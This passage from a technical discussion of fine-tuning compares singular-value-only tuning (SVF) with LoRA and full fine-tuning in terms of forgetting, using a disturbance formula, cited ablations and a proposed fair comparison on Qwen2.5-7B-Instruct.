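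In the same experiment, changing the strengths was enough to change how much the model forgot. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) likewise found that accuracy on the pretrained task fell as the singular values of a LoRA update grew. However, those values measure the size of the update, not the strengths of the pretrained directions.

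Rescaling can disturb old behaviour without any rotation. If training changes the singular values by m₁, m₂ and so on, the average squared change in the layer's output on old inputs is

m₁²E[(v₁·x)²] + m₂²E[(v₂·x)²] + …

where E is the average over those inputs. The damage can be large if a singular value moves far or if old inputs lie mostly along its input direction. In the 2 × 2 example, singular-value-only tuning moved the output for the unseen input (1, 0) eight times as far as unrestricted training did. If old inputs pointed equally in all directions, the average squared disturbance would be 50 times larger with the directions fixed.

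Real models can also lose abilities this way. In the Transformer² ablation, supervised training of singular values lowered the model's MATH score by six points, while training LoRA on the same solutions barely lowered it. Training the singular values with RL also barely changed the score, so the objective mattered more than keeping the singular vectors fixed. FuRA's half-frozen version retained commonsense accuracy better than full fine-tuning, but it let the input directions change.

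*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) compares methods, including SVF, for continual fine-tuning, in which a model learns from several domains. After training with LoRA and several of its variants, about 96% or more of the singular directions had no close match among the pretrained ones. The share was much lower with SVF, and the unmatched directions carried almost none of the total strength. If SVF kept the directions exactly fixed, all of them should have had a match. The unmatched directions may be ones with nearly equal or near-zero singular values, which a new decomposition can combine differently.

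This confirms that SVF stays close to the pretrained directions, but the lack of a matching direction does not measure forgetting. A fair test would train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics data with plain SVFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning, then compare safety and instruction following at checkpoints with equal mathematics scores. Otherwise, a method could appear to forget less because it had learned less.
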